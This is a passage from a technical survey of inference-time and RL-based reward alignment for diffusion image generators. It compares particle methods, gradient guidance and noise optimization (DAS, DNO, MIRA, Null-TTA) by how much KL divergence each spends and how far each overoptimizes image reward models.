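The counting argument assumes that every candidate is drawn from the base model, so it fails once the proposals use the reward's gradient. A gradient step can move all the candidates to places the base model would almost never reach. Even a single particle with no selection can then have a large divergence, depending on the size of the shifts. A limit on the total divergence would also have to include the average log ratio of the proposal's density to the base model's along the output's path, which $K$ does not bound.

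### Weight degeneracy

SMC is prone to weight degeneracy, in which one particle has nearly all the weight and the others contribute almost nothing, whenever the target is far from the particles. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces this to proposals that stay close to the base model. The reward affects the particles only after they have moved, so when good paths are rare, most particles end up in low-reward regions before the sampler weights them.

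Oh and colleagues point out that the number of particles needed can grow exponentially with the KL divergence between the proposals and the target. As a rough guide, reaching a target 5 nats away in a single selection takes on the order of $e^5 \approx 150$ particles, and reaching one 10 nats away takes about 22,000. Splitting the 10 nats into ten one-nat stages would require only a few particles per stage. This is the main advantage of selecting during denoising, but it depends on the intermediate estimates being informative.

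Degeneracy lowers the reward because the run no longer has $K$ distinct candidates. If 16 particles collapse to copies of one near the start, when the reward estimates are close to random, the surviving particle is close to a random draw, and later selections can only choose among variations on it. The run may then score little better than one with far fewer particles, although it still uses the compute of 16.

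Resampling also makes the outputs of one run more alike, because particles that share a late ancestor have the same composition and differ only in detail. This happens even when all the weights are equal. With four equally weighted particles and simple random resampling, each particle has a 32% chance of leaving no copies, and after about six resamplings on average, all four descend from the same starting noise. To reduce this loss, Kim and colleagues use a less random resampling scheme and the effective-sample-size threshold.

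This loss of diversity doesn't affect someone who takes one image from each of many independent runs. It also doesn't show up in the KL divergence of a single output, which describes how one image is distributed, not how much it resembles the others in its run. For example, a run could return 16 nearly identical parrots, each of which would be an ordinary image for the base model.

### Steering without gradients

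Feynman–Kac steering, which Singhal and colleagues introduced in 2025, is close to the basic procedure above. It is named after a formula that reweights random paths by a product of factors, called potentials, one for each step. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the method computes the potentials from intermediate reward estimates and uses them to resample the particles. It can use any reward that returns a number, including an object detector or a file-size rule. Adding particles improves the results without changing the base model's weights.

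The potentials determine when selection happens. If every potential is 1 except the last, which is $\exp(r(x_0)/\alpha)$, the particles develop independently and are selected only once the images are finished. This is the softened best-of-n rule from the previous section. Potentials based on earlier estimates have the same product over a full path, and therefore the same target, but they apply some of the selection sooner. This saves computation on poor candidates but risks dropping good ones. As long as the proposals come from the base model, the limit of $m\log K$ applies.

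Jain and colleagues describe value-based decoding, a group of methods that draw several candidates for the next denoising step, keep the one with the highest estimated value, and continue from there. This is blockwise best-of-n with blocks of one step. With four candidates at each of 50 steps, the KL divergence is at most 31.8 nats. These methods select candidates for each image separately, so a batch doesn't collapse onto one ancestor.

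Always keeping the best candidate can waste much of that divergence. Four candidates for the next step differ only by one small amount of noise, so their estimated rewards may be almost equal. Choosing among them with exponential weights would then be nearly random and add almost nothing to the path KL, whereas always keeping the best can add as much as 0.64 nats, however small the difference in reward.

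### Gradient proposals and tempering

DAS, the method from Kim and colleagues, moves the particles toward higher rewards before weighting them. It draws the next state from

$$q(x_{t-1}\,|\,x_t) = \mathcal{N}\!\left(\mu_{\text{base}}(x_t,t) + \sigma_t^2\,\frac{\lambda_{t-1}}{\alpha}\nabla_{x_t}\hat r(x_t),\ \sigma_t^2 I\right),$$

which is the base model's step with its mean shifted along the gradient of the estimated reward. The weight then has to account for the shift:

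$$w = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(x_{t-1}|x_t)}{q(x_{t-1}|x_t)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\lambda_{t-1}\hat r(x_{t-1})-\lambda_t\hat r(x_t)}{\alpha}\right).$$

The first factor is small when a particle has moved somewhere the base model was unlikely to take it, so the particle keeps a high weight only if its reward rose enough to compensate. With infinitely many particles, this correction is exact and the outputs follow the reward-tilted distribution. The correction is weak with four particles, and if the gradient has pushed all of them too far, the sampler can only select the least bad one.

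Kim and colleagues use the multiplier $\lambda$ to introduce the reward gradually, which keeps its influence small while estimates of it are poor. They call this tempering. After $s$ denoising steps, $\lambda$ is $(1+\gamma)^s - 1$, up to a maximum of 1. With their usual $\gamma$ of 0.008 and 100 steps, $\lambda$ is 0.08 after ten steps and 0.49 after fifty, and it reaches 1 after about ninety. The effective temperature at step ten is therefore about 12 times the final one.

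Kim and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for tempering. They derive an upper bound on the sampling error when there are many particles, and prove that tempering never raises the bound. This doesn't prove that tempering reduces the error itself, and we can infer little from it about runs with four to 16 particles, so the experiments are better evidence.

### Tests of DAS

Kim and colleagues first tested DAS on a two-dimensional problem where they could plot the correct answer. The base model generated points from a mixture of Gaussians. One reward, $-X^2/100 - Y^2$, mainly favours points near the horizontal axis, and the other, $-X^2 - (Y-1)^2/10$, mainly favours points near the vertical axis. Both reward-tilted distributions have several separate clusters, or modes.

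They compared reinforcement learning, reward backpropagation, gradient guidance and DAS. Both training methods missed some of the clusters. Guidance without particles left too many points with low rewards. DAS covered every cluster and had the lowest earth mover's distance from the target. This distance is how far the points would have to move, on average, to turn one set into the other.

The researchers attribute the missing clusters to the training objective, which minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)$. This divergence heavily penalizes placing probability where the target has almost none, but only lightly penalizes omitting a whole cluster. In a follow-up, Kim and colleagues found that the starting weights matter too. A small network trained from scratch, with the gradient of the target's log density built into it, covered all the clusters under a similar objective. The same design did not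 cover them all when training began from the base model's weights. DAS still matched the target more closely than any of these networks.

The test shows that DAS can sample from a tilted distribution whose modes are well separated, at least in two dimensions. An image latent has thousands of dimensions, and the correct distribution can't be plotted for comparison. The test also can't show whether the target is worth sampling from, since the reward may be flawed.

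Kim and colleagues ran DAS with Stable Diffusion 1.5, using the aesthetic score as the reward and ImageReward as a held-out check. With tempering, four or eight particles were enough for high values of both scores, whereas without it ImageReward stayed low even with 32. Tempering also kept the particles closer to the latent manifold, roughly the set of latents that correspond to plausible images. This is probably because, without tempering, the gradient moves the particles strongly in the early steps, when the estimated reward is unreliable, and the later weights can't correct the resulting errors.

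The DAS paper also compares DAS with best-of-n and with plain SMC, which used only the base model's proposals, at 1 to 128 particles. PickScore was the reward, and HPSv2 was the held-out check. With the same amount of computation, DAS scored highest on both. Plain SMC gained more from extra computation than best-of-n, which improved little beyond a certain point. HPSv2 usually agrees closely with PickScore, so its rise is only weak evidence that the pictures improved. DAS also reached high scores with more diverse outputs than trained models, but that comparison depends on how far each model was trained.

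### Better starting noise

All these methods normally start from ordinary Gaussian noise, which Oh and colleagues argue is the main bottleneck for difficult prompts. Suppose only a fraction $\varepsilon$ of starting arrays have a one-step prediction with a high reward. They prove that if the reward gap is large enough compared with $\alpha$, the KL divergence between suitably tilted starting noise and ordinary noise is at least of order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ is 6.9 nats, and a run with 16 particles has a 1.6% chance of including at least one good start.

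How much this matters depends on whether the first prediction is reliable. Jain and colleagues found such predictions nearly random at high noise, so a poor prediction at that stage doesn't mean the particle will produce a poor image. Oh and colleagues' argument is stronger for models that generate an image in a few steps, because their early predictions tend to be more accurate and a particle has fewer later steps in which to recover.

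Their remedy, PATHS, searches for good starting noise before the SMC run. It runs several chains that adjust the noise in small random steps, each at a different temperature. The hot chains explore widely, and periodic swaps move the promising noise they find into the cold chains, which settle near high rewards. Oh and colleagues report consistent gains over DAS on prompts that specify a layout or a number of objects.

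This search adds to the divergence before denoising starts. The particles no longer begin as draws from the base model, so the counting limit doesn't apply, and a calculation that includes only the denoising steps would underestimate the divergence.

### Learning from earlier paths

Ordinary SMC discards the information from each run when the run ends. Diffusion Tree Sampling, from Jain and colleagues, stores it in a tree of partly denoised images. Each round starts at the root and moves down, choosing branches with high estimated values more often. When it reaches a node with room for another branch, it adds one and completes the image with ordinary denoising steps. It then scores the finished image and uses the score to update the soft value of every node on the path.

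The advantage is that decisions at high noise gradually come to depend on real rewards instead of one-step guesses. Jain and colleagues prove that the samples converge to the reward-tilted distribution as the number of rounds grows, so $\alpha$ again sets the divergence in the limit. On two small image datasets, the method matched the FID of the best alternative with as little as a tenth of the computation. A greedy version searches for a single high-reward image instead of sampling from the target, so $\alpha$ no longer determines the final divergence, and a longer search can keep increasing it.

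TRI-TSMC, which Wang and colleagues published in May 2026, instead learns to propose better particles. It multiplies the probability of each possible next state by a twisting function, which estimates how promising that state is. The ideal twisting function is

$$\psi^*_t(x_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[\exp(r(x_0)/\alpha)\,\big|\,x_t\big],$$

the exponential of the soft value divided by $\alpha$. With this function, every particle would already follow the reward-tilted distribution and all the weights would be equal. Degeneracy would disappear, and even a single particle would have the full divergence that $\alpha$ specifies.

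No one can compute the ideal function for an image generator, so TRI-TSMC approximates it in rounds. Let $P_i$ be the distribution of paths in round $i$ and $\pi$ the reward-tilted distribution of paths. Each round aims for the distribution

$$q_i^* = \arg\min_q\ \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,P_i)\le\epsilon.$$

The solution is a softened reweighting of the paths the sampler has just produced, and the method fits the next twisting function to those weighted paths. The limit $\epsilon$ keeps any one round from relying on a few extreme weights. It doesn't limit the distance from the base model, because it applies only to the change from the previous round, and these small changes can accumulate.

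Wang and colleagues report better scores on the main reward than other sampling-time methods achieve with the same computation, for both text and images, and a trade-off between quality and diversity. A sampler that reaches its target more reliably has a larger divergence than one limited by degeneracy, so a temperature that was harmless with a weak sampler may be too low for a stronger one.

### Measuring the divergence of a run

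Kim and colleagues evaluate DAS with held-out rewards, diversity scores and distance from the latent manifold rather than KL divergence, so their results don't show how many nats of divergence a run produces. Calculating this exactly would be hard because an output's probability depends on all the other particles that might have been in the run with it.

SMC does provide an estimate of the divergence of its target, the reward-tilted distribution. Multiplying together the average unnormalized weights from each selection gives an estimate of the normalizer $Z$. Dividing the average final reward by $\alpha$ and subtracting $\log Z$ gives the divergence estimate. But the samples from a run with few particles may be far from the target distribution, and when the weights are degenerate, the estimate of $Z$ is unreliable too.

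A lower bound is easier to get, and it works for any sampler, including those that use gradients. By the data processing inequality, reducing each image to a yes-or-no property cannot increase the divergence. One can therefore measure how often the property occurs before and after steering and compute the KL divergence between the two rates. If 90% of a sampler's outputs score above the base model's 99th percentile, for example, the divergence is at least

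$$0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.01} + 0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.99} \approx 3.8\ \text{nats}.$$

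## How far do reward gradients applied during sampling move the outputs?

Best-of-n and the simpler particle methods choose among candidates that the base model proposes, which limits their KL divergence. Methods that push the sampler along the reward's gradient have no such limit. Moving every number in a latent by a tenth of a standard deviation at one denoising step adds 82 nats of path KL. Best-of-n would need about $10^{36}$ images to reach that figure. How much of the path KL ends up in the finished images is much harder to determine.

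### Guidance through a one-step estimate

Gradient guidance uses the same one-step estimate of the clean image, $\hat x_0(x_t)$, that particle methods score. At each step, the sampler works out which small change to the noisy latent would raise the estimate's score fastest, and adds some multiple of that change to the ordinary denoising step. Xie, Guo and Gong (2026), in *HyperAlign*, write out the gradient for a diffusion model, which is equivalent to

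$$\nabla_{x_t} r(\hat x_0) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{a_t}}\left(I-\sqrt{1-a_t}\,\frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta}{\partial x_t}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial r}{\partial \hat x_0}.$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's noise prediction, and $a_t$ rises from near 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean latent. The last factor measures how the reward changes with the clean image, and the bracket measures how the clean image changes with the noisy latent. Computing the bracket requires backpropagating through the whole generator at every step.

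*RadAG* (Jeon and Kim, 2026) avoids most of that computation. It stops the gradient at one late attention layer, alters that layer's attention to lower the reward, and steers away from the resulting prediction. On two FLUX.2 models, it reached a higher target reward than the other methods Jeon and Kim tried, in 30–65% less time. They also prove that a small enough update raises the reward of the one-step estimate, but the proof doesn't cover the finished image, which may differ a great deal from that estimate.

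### Errors early in sampling

Exact guidance would follow the gradient of the soft value. Kim and colleagues explain that most guidance methods instead use the reward of the one-step estimate, which is unreliable early in sampling.

The gradient can also have the wrong size. Suppose an image is a single number that has mean $m$ and variance $v$ given the current latent. If the reward is $-x^2/2$ and the temperature is $\alpha$, the exact push on $m$ is $-m/(\alpha+v)$, but the one-step estimate gives $-m/\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the estimated push is ten times too strong when $v = 0.9$, as it might be near the start of sampling, and only 10% too strong when $v = 0.01$. For a reward that curves upward, such as $x^2/2$, the estimated push is too weak, so no single adjustment to the guidance strength would fix the problem for every reward.

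Xie and colleagues measured how fast the predicted clean image changes during denoising, averaged over 1,000 prompts. In both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX, it changed fastest at the start and slowed steadily as the sampler moved from coarse structure to fine detail. An early gradient therefore improves a predicted image that will soon look quite different.

Waiting for a better estimate limits what guidance can change. *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* (2026) describes a method that relies on the same kind of one-step estimate but applies guidance only during a short window. In a 100-step run of Stable Diffusion 1.5, guidance at steps 20–24 improved neither ImageReward nor GenEval. Guidance at steps 80–84 improved ImageReward but not GenEval, because the composition was already settled. The best window was in the middle, near the point where the correlation between estimated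 and final reward passes 0.6. The test used one random seed, so the exact position is uncertain.

### The price of a shift

Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses a latent of $4\times64\times64 = 16{,}384$ numbers for a 512-pixel image. The per-step formula from the introduction, the squared shift over twice the variance, gives the cost of moving all of them at once:

| Shift of each number (standard deviations of the step's noise) | Path KL, one step (nats) | Path KL, 50 such steps (nats) | Largest possible effect of one step on any image property |
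|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.4 | 5 percentage points |
| 0.01 | 0.8 | 41 | 48 percentage points |
| 0.1 | 82 | 4,096 | no useful limit |

The last column gives the total variation distance between the shifted and unshifted steps. Later steps cannot increase this distance if the sampler follows the base model afterwards. So if one step shifts every number by a hundredth of a standard deviation, the share of vivid parrots, or of parrots with two beaks, can change by at most 48 percentage points.

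The 82 nats in the last row are enough to allow almost any change in the images, but the images need not change much. The later denoising steps might remove the shift as if it were noise, or the shift might change the background. A reward gradient probably survives those steps better than a random shift of the same size, because it points in directions that alter the predicted clean image. That is a reason to expect some visible effect, but we still don't know how many of the 82 nats reach the output.

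We can also work out what a nat buys. In DAS, the particle method from Kim and colleagues, the full-strength shift is $\sigma_t^2\nabla\hat r/\alpha$. Its cost and its first-order gain in estimated reward are

$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{\sigma_t^2\,\|\nabla \hat r\|^2}{2\alpha^2}, \qquad \text{gain} = \frac{\sigma_t^2\,\|\nabla \hat r\|^2}{\alpha} = 2\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

Halving the temperature doubles the gain in estimated reward and quadruples the KL divergence. At the temperature of 0.01 that DAS uses for the aesthetic score, the estimated score rises by 0.02 points per nat, so a gain of one point requires 50 nats. Where the estimate is wrong, sampling still adds the KL divergence but may not raise the reward of the finished image.

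Other guidance methods add a fixed multiple of the gradient instead of scaling it by $\sigma_t^2$. The same shift then increases the KL divergence more in the later steps, where the sampler adds less fresh noise.

### Samplers without fresh noise

For a deterministic sampler, any guidance makes the path KL infinite, even when its effect is too weak to see. The output KL may still be finite. If the base sampler is invertible, running it backwards from a guided image gives the starting noise that would have produced the same image without guidance. The KL divergence between the distribution of these equivalent noises and a standard Gaussian equals the output KL of the latents. If guidance shifted every number in the equivalent noise by 0.1, the output KL would be 82 nats, and this figure would be exact, not an upper bound.

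Real guidance moves the equivalent noise by different amounts for different seeds. Calculating the divergence then requires tracking how the guided sampler stretches and compresses volume in 16,384 dimensions, which takes a lot of computation. Calculating a path KL from a stochastic version of the sampler takes less, but the result depends on how much noise the sampler adds. Doubling $\sigma_t$ cuts the KL from a given shift to a quarter. Path KLs from samplers with different noise schedules are therefore not comparable, even when the images look alike.

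### Too little reward or too much force

Some researchers complain that guidance gains too little reward, and others complain of the opposite. Kim and colleagues, and Xie and colleagues, make the first complaint. Xie and colleagues say the gain is too small because guidance responds only to the reward at the current step and acts from outside the model's learned dynamics.

The clearest numbers come from Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*. They tested loss-guided diffusion on Stable Diffusion 1.5. This method averages the gradient over several random guesses at the clean image. With two different numbers of guesses, it reached aesthetic scores of 5.34 and 5.22, both slightly below the unguided model's 5.37. Targeting HPSv2 or PickScore didn't raise those scores either. Tang and colleagues wrote their own implementation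 of this rival method, so better tuning might have helped. But guidance also left too many points with low rewards in Kim and colleagues' two-dimensional test.

Strong guidance can push the latent out of the range that decodes to natural images, as happened when Kim and colleagues ran DAS without tempering.

*Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) introduces AlignGraft, which steers a larger generator using the difference between a small generator's predictions before and after reward training. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 models, every metric rose to a broad peak as the guidance strength increased, then fell. For preference and compositional rewards, the peak was at a strength of 2 to 4. If the latents stayed the same, going from 2 to 4 would quadruple the path KL of each step, so the peak covers a large range of divergences.

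The paper calls this decline the onset of overoptimization, but the target scores fall too, which looks more like the generator failing because the sampler was pushed too hard. The guidance comes from a pair of models, so the peak may be at a different point with a true reward gradient.

Applying reward gradients during sampling can produce a large path KL, damaged images and a disappointing reward in the same run. Early gradients add to the path KL by making changes that later steps undo or contradict, so the final reward barely moves. Increasing the gradient strength to compensate moves the latent into regions where the network had little or no training, which makes its predictions worse.

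### Optimizing the noise instead

Noise optimization scores the fully denoised image instead of a one-step estimate. It passes the reward's gradient back through every denoising step to the noise, changes the noise slightly, and generates the image again. Tang and colleagues' version, Direct Noise Optimization (DNO), adjusts both the starting noise and the fresh noise added at each of the 50 steps. This gives the optimizer about 50 times as many numbers to adjust, and they found that the reward rose much faster.

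Tang and colleagues prove that each round raises the average reward over random seeds if the step size is small enough. With no regularizer, the divergence can rise along with it indefinitely. Suppose that repeated rounds pull one noise value towards the value with the best reward, here zero, and shrink its spread from 1 to $s$. Its divergence from ordinary noise is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log\frac1s - \frac{1-s^2}{2}.$$

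The divergence is 0.32 nats when the spread has halved, 1.81 when it is a tenth of the original, and 4.11 when it is a hundredth. Each further halving adds almost 0.69 nats, so the divergence grows without limit as the runs converge on the maximum. If the spread halved for each of the 16,384 numbers in a latent, the total divergence would be about 5,200 nats.

These figures are for the noise, and the output KL can be smaller. But if runs from different seeds all end exactly on maxima of the reward, the output KL usually grows without limit too, because the base model has essentially no chance of producing an image there. A real run stops after a limited number of rounds, so its divergence depends on the step size, the number of rounds and how many directions shrink.

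Tang and colleagues describe three ways the ascent can also stop early. The image may reach a local maximum of the reward, changes in the noise may stop affecting the image, or every change the noise can make to the image may leave the reward unchanged to first order. They illustrate the last case with a reward for height and a generator that produces only points on a horizontal line. No change to the noise can move a point off the line, so the optimizer never moves anything and the divergence stays at zero. Limits on what the generator can produce can therefore protect it from a bad reward, provided the noise stays within the range the network was trained on.

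### A penalty for untypical noise

Tang and colleagues argue that optimized noise often falls outside the range that random sampling typically produces. An array of 16,384 independent Gaussian numbers has a length of about 128, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. The all-zero array has the highest probability density, but random sampling almost never comes near it. When they gave Stable Diffusion this array, the image contained nothing recognizable. An array made by repeating one block of random numbers four times also gave a poor image, even though its length was typical.

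Their remedy is a penalty based on two statistical tests. They split the noise into $m$ groups of $k$ numbers, usually pairs, and check whether the average group is close to zero and whether the numbers within groups have the right variances and correlations. For the first test, if $M_1$ is the length of the average group, the probability of a value at least that large in genuine noise is at most

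$$p_1 = \min\left\{1,\ 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{mM_1^2}{2k}\right)\right\}.$$

A similar bound, $p_2$, covers the variances and correlations. DNO then maximizes

$$r(x_0) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\Pi}\big[\log p_1(\Pi z) + \log p_2(\Pi z)\big],$$

where $z$ is the noise and $\Pi$ is a random shuffle of its entries. Gaussian noise has no preferred order, so a shuffled array should pass the same tests. Using 100 shuffles per round makes it harder for a pattern to escape them.

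This penalty does not cap KL divergence. If optimization raises every number in a latent by 0.1, $p_1$ falls to about $3\times10^{-18}$ and the penalty is large. If it raises half of them by 0.1 and lowers the other half by the same amount, in a fixed scattered pattern, the average stays near zero and the variance grows by only 1%, too little for the tests to detect. Both changes produce a KL divergence of 82 nats. The penalty keeps each latent looking like ordinary noise, but the latents from many runs can still concentrate in a small part of the range that ordinary noise covers.

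Tang and colleagues first tested the penalty on rewards that contradict the prompt. They asked for black animals while maximizing brightness, and for white animals while maximizing darkness, with 1,000 seeds. Without the penalty, a duck that was supposed to be black looked blue after about 20 rounds and white after 50. The noise had already become very untypical by the time the duck looked blue. The penalty slowed the optimization a little, but the images matched their prompts better throughout, as measured by CLIPScore and a second image-text score. The researchers also show pairs of images with nearly equal reward, in which the unpenalized animal is more often the wrong colour. Comparing images at equal reward is fairer than comparing them after equal numbers of rounds, but these pairs are only a few selected examples.

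They then optimized the aesthetic score, HPSv2 or PickScore and tracked the other two, with and without the penalty. The noise became atypical much more slowly than with brightness. When they optimized the aesthetic score without the penalty, HPSv2 and PickScore fell. With the penalty, both stopped falling, and the aesthetic score rose about as fast as before.

The next table shows the scores with the penalty. Each column comes from runs that targeted that score.

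| Method | Aesthetic score | HPSv2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.37 | 0.278 | 21.11 |
| Best-of-n, 10 minutes | 6.53 | 0.298 | 22.09 |
| DNO, 1 minute | 5.75 | 0.285 | 21.25 |
| DNO, 3 minutes | 7.20 | 0.303 | 23.17 |
| DNO, 5 minutes | 8.59 | 0.324 | 25.13 |

Within three minutes, DNO passes the scores that best-of-n reaches in ten. The evidence that the images remain good is weaker. All three scores build on CLIP, so they miss some of the same flaws, and a held-out score that only stops falling is not evidence that people would like the images more.

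### MIRA's surrogate for image-space KL

Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *MIRA*, argue that a penalty on the noise is the wrong kind of constraint, because a tiny change in noise can produce a very different image. They prove this for a simple process, $x_{t-1} = \theta x_t + \epsilon_t$, where each step multiplies the current value by $\theta$ and adds noise of variance $\sigma^2$. With $\theta$ above 1 and many steps, two starting values $z$ and $z_0$ lead to output distributions whose divergence is close to

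$$\frac{(\theta^2-1)(z-z_0)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

A large $\theta$ makes this large, however close the starting values are.

MIRA therefore tries to penalize the KL divergence between the images from the optimized noise $z$ and those from the original noise $z_0$. This can't be computed directly, so Zhai and colleagues start from the path KL, which is an upper bound, and approximate it. Their loss is

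$$-r(x_0) + \beta\sum_t \sigma_t^2\Big(\|s(x_t|z_0)\|^2 - \|s(x_t|z)\|^2\Big),$$

where $s$ is the gradient of the log density at each step, which a diffusion model estimates as part of denoising, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

This is quite different from the KL divergence used elsewhere in this subject, because the reference is one seed rather than the base model. Two ordinary seeds might give a red parrot and a blue one, and the divergence between them would be large even though the base model produces both. The penalty therefore discourages any move away from the original image, including moves to other natural images.

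The approximation is also no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound. MIRA's algorithm sums the squared terms along the original and new trajectories separately, then subtracts one total from the other. Two quite different images can have equal totals, and the difference can be negative, unlike a KL divergence. If we take the derivation's formula for $s$ literally, each term is the squared length of the fresh noise at that step, so the surrogate would respond only to shrinking noise. Zhai and colleagues say the surrogate's tightness still needs analysis.

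On 45 animal prompts, the surrogate stayed near zero for MIRA over 50 rounds and grew substantially for DNO. This is unsurprising, since MIRA minimizes the surrogate. CMMD, a separate measure of the distance between sets of images based on CLIP features, is more informative. Measured against 900 images from the base model, it was 0.063 for MIRA and 0.281 for DNO. DNO's noise penalty was switched on but evidently didn't keep the images close to the base model's.

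The two methods also reached very different rewards, though. The average aesthetic score was 5.37 for the base model, 5.65 for MIRA and 9.04 for DNO. We can compare these gains with best-of-n by expressing them in standard deviations. Zhai and colleagues' best-of-50 images averaged 6.11, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.33 within each prompt if the scores are Gaussian, and their results for 30 and 40 images imply the same value. MIRA's gain is then 0.84 standard deviations, about what best-of-3 would achieve, and needs only 0.36 nats of KL divergence. DNO's gain is 11 standard deviations and needs at least 62 nats. The Gaussian assumption is unreliable that far from the mean, but DNO clearly optimized the reward very hard, while MIRA did so very lightly.

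Zhai and colleagues used GPT-4o and human volunteers to compare images:

| MIRA compared with | Target reward | Judge | MIRA preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNO, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Aesthetic score | GPT-4o | 80.0% |
| DNO, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Aesthetic score | People | 80.3% |
| DNO, SDXL | HPSv2 | People | 55.8% |
| ReNO, SDXL-Turbo | HPSv2 | People | 63.4% |
| Feynman–Kac steering, equal time | Aesthetic score | GPT-4o | 57.8% |
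| Best-of-50, equal time | Aesthetic score | GPT-4o | 53.3% |
| DAS, equal time | Aesthetic score | GPT-4o | 37.8% |

(ReNO is another noise-optimization method, designed for one-step generators.) The human result on Stable Diffusion 1.5 is good evidence that DNO's highest-scoring images look worse to people than lightly optimized ones. The GPT-4o results are weaker evidence because GPT-4o was instructed to avoid vivid colours, sharpening and oversaturation, which are the usual signs of heavy optimization.

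These results don't show that MIRA's surrogate is better than stopping DNO sooner. In Tang and colleagues' table, DNO had an aesthetic score of 5.75 after one minute, higher than MIRA's score after five minutes. Comparing MIRA with DNO stopped after one minute would test the surrogate itself. Zhai and colleagues note that stopping MIRA early would improve the match to the prompt but lower the reward.

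When they increased the number of denoising steps, DNO's reward climbed steeply while MIRA's stayed nearly flat, which they present as another sign of hacking. But DNO optimizes the noise at every step, so more steps also give it more noise values to adjust, and one would expect a higher reward even without hacking.

When a reward has no gradient, Tang and colleagues estimate one by making small changes and comparing scores. Changing the image directly worked badly for the aesthetic score, which is meaningless for noisy images, so they change the noise and generate the image again. In Zhai and colleagues' examples with file size as the reward, DNO's images fade until they are nearly blank. A version of MIRA for rewards without gradients kept the blue pig and yellow rabbit that the prompts asked for.

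### Penalizing path KL during sampling

Kim, Gouk and Hospedales (2025), in *Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation*, penalize the path KL itself. Their method, Null-TTA, uses the fact that most generators make two noise predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and extrapolate from the second towards the first. It leaves the noise alone and optimizes the vectors that represent the empty prompt. The penalty at each step is proportional to

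$$\|\tilde\epsilon(x_t,\phi') - \tilde\epsilon(x_t,\phi)\|^2,$$

the squared change in the combined prediction when the new vectors $\phi'$ replace the original $\phi$. With the right coefficient, this is exactly the per-step Gaussian formula. A second term keeps $\phi'$ close to $\phi$. The penalty is strongest early, when the one-step estimate is least reliable, and weakens as sampling goes on.

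With PickScore as the target, on Stable Diffusion 1.5, they report these averages:

| Method | PickScore (target) | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.218 | 5.23 | 0.34 | 0.279 |
| DAS | 0.258 | 5.38 | 0.87 | 0.289 |
| DNO | 0.289 | 5.08 | 0.40 | 0.290 |
| Null-TTA | 0.315 | 5.43 | 0.95 | 0.294 |

DNO raised PickScore substantially, but its aesthetic score fell below the base model's. Null-TTA reached a higher PickScore than DNO and also did better on every held-out score, so weaker optimization can't explain its advantage, though it might explain MIRA's. Kim, Gouk and Hospedales attribute the advantage to optimizing in the text-embedding space, where small changes tend to alter the meaning of a picture instead of adding patterns that only the reward model responds to.

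The experiment doesn't separate that explanation from the effect of the KL penalty. Null-TTA also draws several candidates for each next latent and keeps the one with the highest estimated reward. With four candidates, this selection could add as much as 0.64 nats of KL divergence per step, or 64 nats over the experiment's 100 steps, and the penalty includes none of it.

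## How much divergence does reinforcement learning spend, and does a KL penalty contain it?

Reinforcement learning has no built-in limit on KL divergence. In best-of-n, the number of draws caps the divergence, but a training run without a penalty can keep moving away from the base model for as long as it continues. In small experiments, a KL penalty has prevented some of the worst damage, such as images that ignore the prompt. The published results include scores and sample images but not the divergence in nats, so it is unclear how far the models moved despite the penalty.

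### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state. In DPOK, Fan and colleagues treat the image generator as the policy. The state is the prompt, the current latent and the step number, and the action is the next, slightly less noisy latent. Only the last step earns a reward, which is the reward model's score for the finished image.

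The training update follows the policy gradient,

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r(x_0)] = \mathbb{E}\Big[r(x_0)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}|x_t)\Big].$$

Because each step is Gaussian, its term in the sum is

$$\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}|x_t) = \Big(\frac{\partial\mu_\theta}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\frac{x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta}{\sigma_t^2}.$$

The difference $x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta$ is the fresh noise that the sampler added. When an image scores well, the update moves the network's predictions toward the noise added while generating it. The method doesn't identify which of the 50 or so steps helped, so the updates are very noisy.

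Policy-gradient methods reduce this noise by comparing each reward with an expected value. Fan and colleagues train a second network to predict the reward. For the prompt "A dog on the moon", they found that this raised the final ImageReward score from 0.86 to 1.51. DDPO, another early method, keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the rewards for each prompt. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO generate a group of $G$ images for one prompt and give each image an advantage,

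$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

which replaces the reward in the update. Images that score above the group average become likelier, and the others become less likely.

An ordinary flow model adds no new noise during sampling, so this kind of update has no random choices to reinforce. Flow-GRPO therefore trains with a stochastic version of the sampler, as Liu, He and Li explain in their survey.

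### What limits the path KL

During training, one can compute the path KL by running the base model on the same latents and adding up the KL at each sampling step. How fast the path KL grows depends on whether successive updates push in the same direction. Suppose each update shifts every number in a 16,384-number latent by a ten-thousandth of a standard deviation at each of 50 sampling steps. A single update then gives a path KL of about 0.004 nats. After 1,000 updates in unrelated directions, the path KL is about 4 nats, but after 1,000 in the same direction it is about 4,100.

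Without a penalty, only the learning rate, the number of updates and clipping hold this growth back. Clipping uses the ratio between a step's probability under the current model and under the model that generated the images,

$$\rho_t = \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}|x_t)}{p_{\text{old}}(x_{t-1}|x_t)}.$$

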